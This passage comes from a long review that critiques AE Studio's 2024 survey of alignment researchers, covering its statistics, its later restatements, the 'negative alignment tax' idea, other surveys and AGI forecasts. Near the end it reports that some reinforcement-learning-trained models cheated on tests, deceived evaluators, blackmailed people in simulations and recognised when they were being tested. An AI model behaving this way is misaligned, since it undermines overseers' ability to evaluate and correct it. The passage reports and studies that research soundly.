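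The missing item matters less when comparing EAs with alignment researchers, because both groups answered the same questions.

### Moral values and politics

AE Studio measured moral values with a scale from *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021). Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong by a handful of basic intuitions, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Harper and Rhodes analysed 428 British voters' answers to the theory's questionnaire and found three clusters instead of the expected six, then broadly confirmed them with 322 other people. The clusters were traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (care for the vulnerable and fair treatment) and liberty (freedom from outside control, with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives").

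Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and their liberty scores were spread around the middle. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion (U = 8,349) and lower on liberty (U = 16,035). Both p-values were close to zero.

The liberty figure, U = 16,035, doesn't fit the stated sample sizes. The test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, and U is the number of pairs in which one group's member scores higher, with ties counting half. With 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers, 16,035 is 51% of the 31,250 pairs, which is far from significant. Either the number is wrong or the test used fewer people. With about 200 EAs, both results would be significant, with alignment researchers scoring higher on liberty in 64% of pairs and EAs scoring higher on compassion in 67%. If AE Studio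 analysed only 200 EAs, 82% of them would be the 164 eligible ones, and Berg's description of the sample would be closer to the truth.

About 80% of the EAs and 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive. Only two EAs and four alignment researchers called themselves conservative. The EA figures look typical of the movement, since *EA Survey 2022* found 76.6% of EAs on the left and 2.9% on the right. The liberty result may largely reflect the same political difference. One of the liberty statements is about the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth, and a more progressive group will tend to agree with that less.

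### Many comparisons and very few women

AE Studio compared many traits, values and opinions but did not report correcting for the number of tests. If you run 20 independent tests where there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For the five Big Five traits, this gives a threshold of 0.01, and both personality differences between the groups would remain significant. Other results are much weaker. Alignment researchers who put less value on future rewards were more favourable to theory work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03), and AE Studio suggested that they feel less urgency about alignment. But this correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation and would not be significant after correcting for even two tests.

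AE Studio also trained a classifier to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their personality and values, and it did better than chance. The most useful input for predicting responses to the statement on pausing or slowing AI was the liberty score, which makes sense. The most useful input for predicting how promising respondents found work on controlling AI was their self-control. AE Studio found this "quite intriguing", but with so many inputs and questions, a few odd pairings will appear by chance.

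The gender comparisons use the smallest groups. Men outnumbered women by about 2 to 1 among the EAs and almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers, which leaves only about a dozen women in the alignment sample. These women were slightly less likely than the men to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, and slightly less likely to think it requires a technical background. They were also more in favor of making the field multidisciplinary. The write-up elsewhere describes these differences as "meaningfully different views", but with 12 women, one changed answer would shift the women's result by about 8 percentage points. AE Studio recommended recruiting more women, and there are good reasons to do that whether or not these differences are real.

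The MATS representative supplied figures from the programme's own intake:

| MATS group | Men per woman |
|---|---|
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 |
| Participants, winter 2023–24 | 4 |
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 |
| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 |

The representative took the drop among applicants as a sign that the field's newcomers were changing quickly. When asked whether its survey showed the same change, AE Studio found no major differences by experience, though the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 when it split the sample at six months of experience. MATS later broke down the research interests of 719 applicants by gender. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Women were also more interested in cooperative AI, which the representative thought fitted women's preference for coexistence in AE Studio's survey.

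## How the findings were used and compared with other surveys, 2024 to 2026

AE Studio has used its own results a good deal. On 18 September 2024 it published *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which opens with the finding that most of the researchers surveyed don't see alignment and capabilities research as mutually exclusive. The company wrote that this result, along with recent events, had made it think harder about how the two are related.

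### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. The cost can be money, research time or lost performance. On the usual view, the best possible tax is zero, which means that developers lose nothing by aligning their system. AE Studio argued that the tax could be negative, because some alignment methods might make a system more capable than it would otherwise have been. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

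1. The incentives to build more powerful AI are too strong for anyone to stop.
2. If a safety method also makes AI more capable, developers will adopt it without any persuasion.
3. Such a method would therefore direct the race for powerful AI towards safe AI.

AE Studio's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The leading developers all use it, and AE Studio suspected they do so mostly to stay competitive. It also quoted a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this training made large models more capable but small ones less capable. AE Studio also cited o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

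RLHF is a weaker example than it looks, because it usually trains a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. One commenter suspected that developers who dropped the "harmless" part would get a more capable model. To use made-up numbers, a raw model might score 50 for usefulness, with training to be helpful adding 30 and training to refuse dangerous requests subtracting 3. The finished model scores 77, so the tax is −27 compared with the raw model, but +3 compared with the 80 that a model without the refusal training would score. Someone deciding whether to bother with safety cares about the second comparison. AE Studio replied that RLHF did far more for GPT-4 than teach it to refuse things, which is true, but the illustration already counts that benefit in the 30 points from training the model to be helpful.

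Another commenter granted that alignment work may improve AI on average, but objected that this doesn't make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose that dangerous AGI needs 100 more units of research and safe AGI 150. Alignment researchers then discover something that saves 20 units on both. Their work has advanced capabilities, so the average tax is negative. Yet dangerous AGI is still 50 units closer than safe AGI and will now arrive sooner. The commenter thought it "way too hasty" to call this situation hopeful.

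AE Studio accepted the distinction and said it wasn't celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. It wanted methods that inherently improve both safety and capability, so that people who just want the most capable AI would choose them over methods that offer similar gains without the safety. In the example, a method like this would cut the safe route from 150 units to 90 and leave the dangerous route at 100. This answers the objection if such methods exist, but AE Studio didn't have one to show. It admitted that RLHF probably won't scale to much more powerful systems, and it called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic".

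The survey offers little support for the claim that alignment makes AI more capable. Someone who denies that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals thinks only that a project can serve both. AE Studio itself drew the more modest conclusion that the relationship between the two deserves more research.

The post also describes the respondents as "over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers". The donation records confirm 93 eligible people, and AE Studio's own funding estimate implies about 100, so "about a hundred" would have been fair.

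The idea has since become central to the company's work. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Shallow Review's index of the field, describes AE Studio's programme as an "empirical search" for negative alignment taxes and estimates that it has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff.

### How "on track" became "fewer than one in ten"

AE Studio has restated its first result, that researchers don't think the field is on track, several times:

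| Date | AE Studio's wording |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Researchers "generally do not believe" that current research is on track |
| 31 May 2024 | "Most alignment researchers we sampled" think we are not on track |
| 2025 | Of "top alignment researchers" surveyed, "fewer than one in ten" believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI |
| November 2026 | "Fewer than one in ten alignment researchers" think that today's methods will be enough to solve alignment before AGI arrives |

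The second version comes from *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, which still limits the claim to a particular group with the words "we sampled." The third comes from the site AE Studio ran in 2025, where the next sentence was "That's a crisis." The fourth is on the company's current alignment page, *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, which gives no date for the figure and doesn't mention a survey. The figure seems to come from the 2024 survey, since AE Studio linked the words "one in ten" to the LessWrong write-up in one copy of the earlier text.

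The number may well be right. The write-up gives no percentages for this item, but anyone can check the number against the public answers.

The rest of the sentence is harder to defend. "Top" doesn't describe the whole group well, though some were surely leading researchers. The respondents were volunteers who answered a forum post, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The present tense is also wrong for answers from early 2024, especially because several well-known researchers have since changed their minds.

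The company also changed the question. Respondents rated whether current alignment research was "on track to solve alignment" before AGI. A researcher could agree with that statement because they expected people to invent better methods along the way, while denying that today's methods will solve the problem.

If the chart confirms the number, AE Studio could accurately write, "In early 2024, fewer than one in ten of the roughly 125 people who answered our survey agreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI." That wording is less dramatic but still striking. The company could also mention the survey's more hopeful result about making significant progress, which neither web page includes.

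The version of the write-up on AE Studio's own website contains a smaller error. Berg and colleagues removed the survey of effective altruists (EAs) from this version but kept the original date of 3 May 2024. They also kept the figure of 2.5 for how much respondents overestimate the value their community puts on intelligence, which now refers to alignment researchers. In the original, AE Studio gave that figure for EAs and said the effect was more dramatic among them, so the figure for alignment researchers should be lower. This looks like an editing accident, since deleting the references to EAs would be enough to produce it.

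### What other surveys and interviews found

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the safety research organisation FAR AI, reports 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their views and partly for their seniority. Their seniority makes the interviews a useful check on the AE Studio survey, whose sample was criticised as too junior.

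Six people named interpretability when asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, though two others were negative about it. Four favoured testing models from the outside, and four favoured work that would help governments regulate AI. Interpretability and outside testing both fall under "understand existing models", the category that AE Studio's respondents also put first, so that preference probably isn't just due to a junior sample.

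The evidence on theory is weaker. Four interviewees complained that past safety research had been too theoretical. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the older work, saying researchers had no capable models to experiment on at the time, but agreed that the best work is now empirical. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre of theoretical work, was available for an interview, and including people from there might have made theory look more popular.

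The interviewer also asked whether the research people favoured could backfire by speeding up capabilities. Interviewees commonly rejected that way of thinking, saying that all useful safety research can in principle make AI more capable and that the alternative is to do none. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, said that work that greatly improves our ability to understand and control AI is worth doing even though much of it "will accelerate progress somewhat". AE Studio had explained its similar result differently, suggesting that researchers think alignment work is unlikely to add much to capabilities.

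The interviews suggest that AE Studio's combined statement about "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development hid a disagreement. Three interviewees wanted to slow AI down in some way. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would have preferred a slower natural pace but opposed the proposals for a pause, so it isn't obvious how he would have answered AE Studio's question. These counts include only people who raised the subject, so they don't measure what share of the field holds each view.

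In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, which is close to what AE Studio should have asked. Respondents could pick up to three. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the US and China. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

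These leaders may still think technical research is important, but that it already gets a larger share of the money. Even so, their answers count against inferring "fund neglected technical approaches" from "the field isn't on track", because many people who are just as worried would rather spend the next dollar on politics. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow range of opinion and then circulated essays promoting some of the views the survey later found. An organiser replied that the event's focus on existential risk did narrow the group, but doubted that the essays had influenced the answers that much.

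The third comparison, with polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), is the least informative. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on disputed questions in alignment in the summer of 2026. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh opened the second round to the public on 30 July with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), after a panel of researchers had answered. On the EA Forum, CaML said the panel had 15 people, but its later report names 14. One of them is Cameron Berg, who led AE Studio's surveys and has since moved to Reciprocal Research.

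Two of the statements resemble AE Studio's. The first concerned s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that 3 of 73 voters agreed that s-risk research is making good progress and is on track. That is about 4%, which is fewer than one in ten, but s-risk research is a small specialty, so the result is little evidence about alignment as a whole.

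The second statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. About 84% of public voters agreed, while the panel was nearly evenly split. This doesn't necessarily contradict the popularity of interpretability in the earlier surveys, because a tool can be promising without being able to catch an AI that is actively trying to fool it. The voters were also readers of the EA Forum rather than a sample of researchers.

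The panel wasn't very representative either. A commenter estimated that about half its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML conceded that it was "definitely" more focused on s-risks. Another reader declined to take part because the statements were so vague that an answer could be anything from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", depending on the definitions.

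### Is alignment on track? Opinion in 2026

None of these surveys repeated AE Studio's statement about being on track, so we don't know how many researchers have changed their minds. Some prominent researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a job in AI safety the previous December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

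Garriga-Alonso gave two main reasons. Models learn a lot about human values from their training text, which many researchers had not expected. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can learn from their mistakes with one model before building the next. If that continues, developers won't have to get alignment right on the first try.

Jan Leike of Anthropic made the most detailed case for progress in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from around the start of 2026. Leike had been nervous earlier in 2025 because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some of the resulting models cheated on tests, deceived people in evaluations or blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, its models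 improved a lot between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple changes to training were often enough, and one of them cut a type of misbehaviour that included blackmail to roughly zero.

The models may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Anthropic looked for this, found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement, but couldn't vouch for other companies' models.

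All this evidence is about AI that people can still supervise. Leike wrote that the field is working "on easy mode", because researchers can read what a model does and tell whether it is any good. Aligning systems whose work people can't understand remains unsolved, and Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer. Leike plans to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, then have it work on the harder problem.

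One reader replied that human science works partly because different researchers make different mistakes and catch each other's. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. This is a serious problem for the plan, because adding more copies won't fix it.

Leike's position also shows why AE Studio's change of wording matters. Leike doesn't think today's methods will align superintelligence, and so belongs with the "nine in ten" on the company's website. But someone with this view could easily agree that the research is on track.

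Others are less reassured. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that the real difficulty begins when models become much more capable than people. Greenblatt has written that the risk could fall to 7% if governments cooperated and the world invested heavily in safety, both of which are far from certain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

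In June, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argued in *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, which also supports AE Studio's complaint that research doesn't cover the field well. Most people in AI safety instead work on evaluations, policy, or making current models behave, and some of this work may help indirectly. A commenter on *PSA* relayed the argument that researchers who work with today's models will drift towards methods that succeed only because those models are weak, but was unsure how much of it to accept. The argument resembles AE Studio's worry about a "local optimum". It is a reason to do more work on superintelligence, though not necessarily through the approaches AE Studio favours.

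### When will AGI arrive?

AE Studio's respondents mostly did not expect AGI within five years, a period that ends in early 2029. That was in line with other forecasts of the time, which *Big Picture AI Safety* cites from a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts and from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave similar dates to the forecasting sites:

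| Forecasters | Number | Date of forecast | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,714 | 2023 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | 154 | 2024 | 2031 |
| Manifold users | 313 | 2024 | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders at the summit | 59 | February 2026 | 2033 |

The definitions differ, so the table doesn't show that forecasts moved later between 2024 and 2026. The summit's definition required AI to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

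Only 22% of the summit's respondents put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more. Most respondents would presumably have given the same answer as AE Studio's sample, even though two of the five years in AE Studio's question had already passed. Still, the 48 who also named the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI gave a median answer of 2030.

These people are probably more inclined than most experts to expect AGI soon, because someone who thinks it is a century away has less reason to work on its dangers. This may partly explain why the broader group of AI researchers gave a much later date, but that group also answered more than two years earlier, and the technology had advanced a lot by 2026.

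Individual forecasters can also be far less certain than a median suggests. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195.
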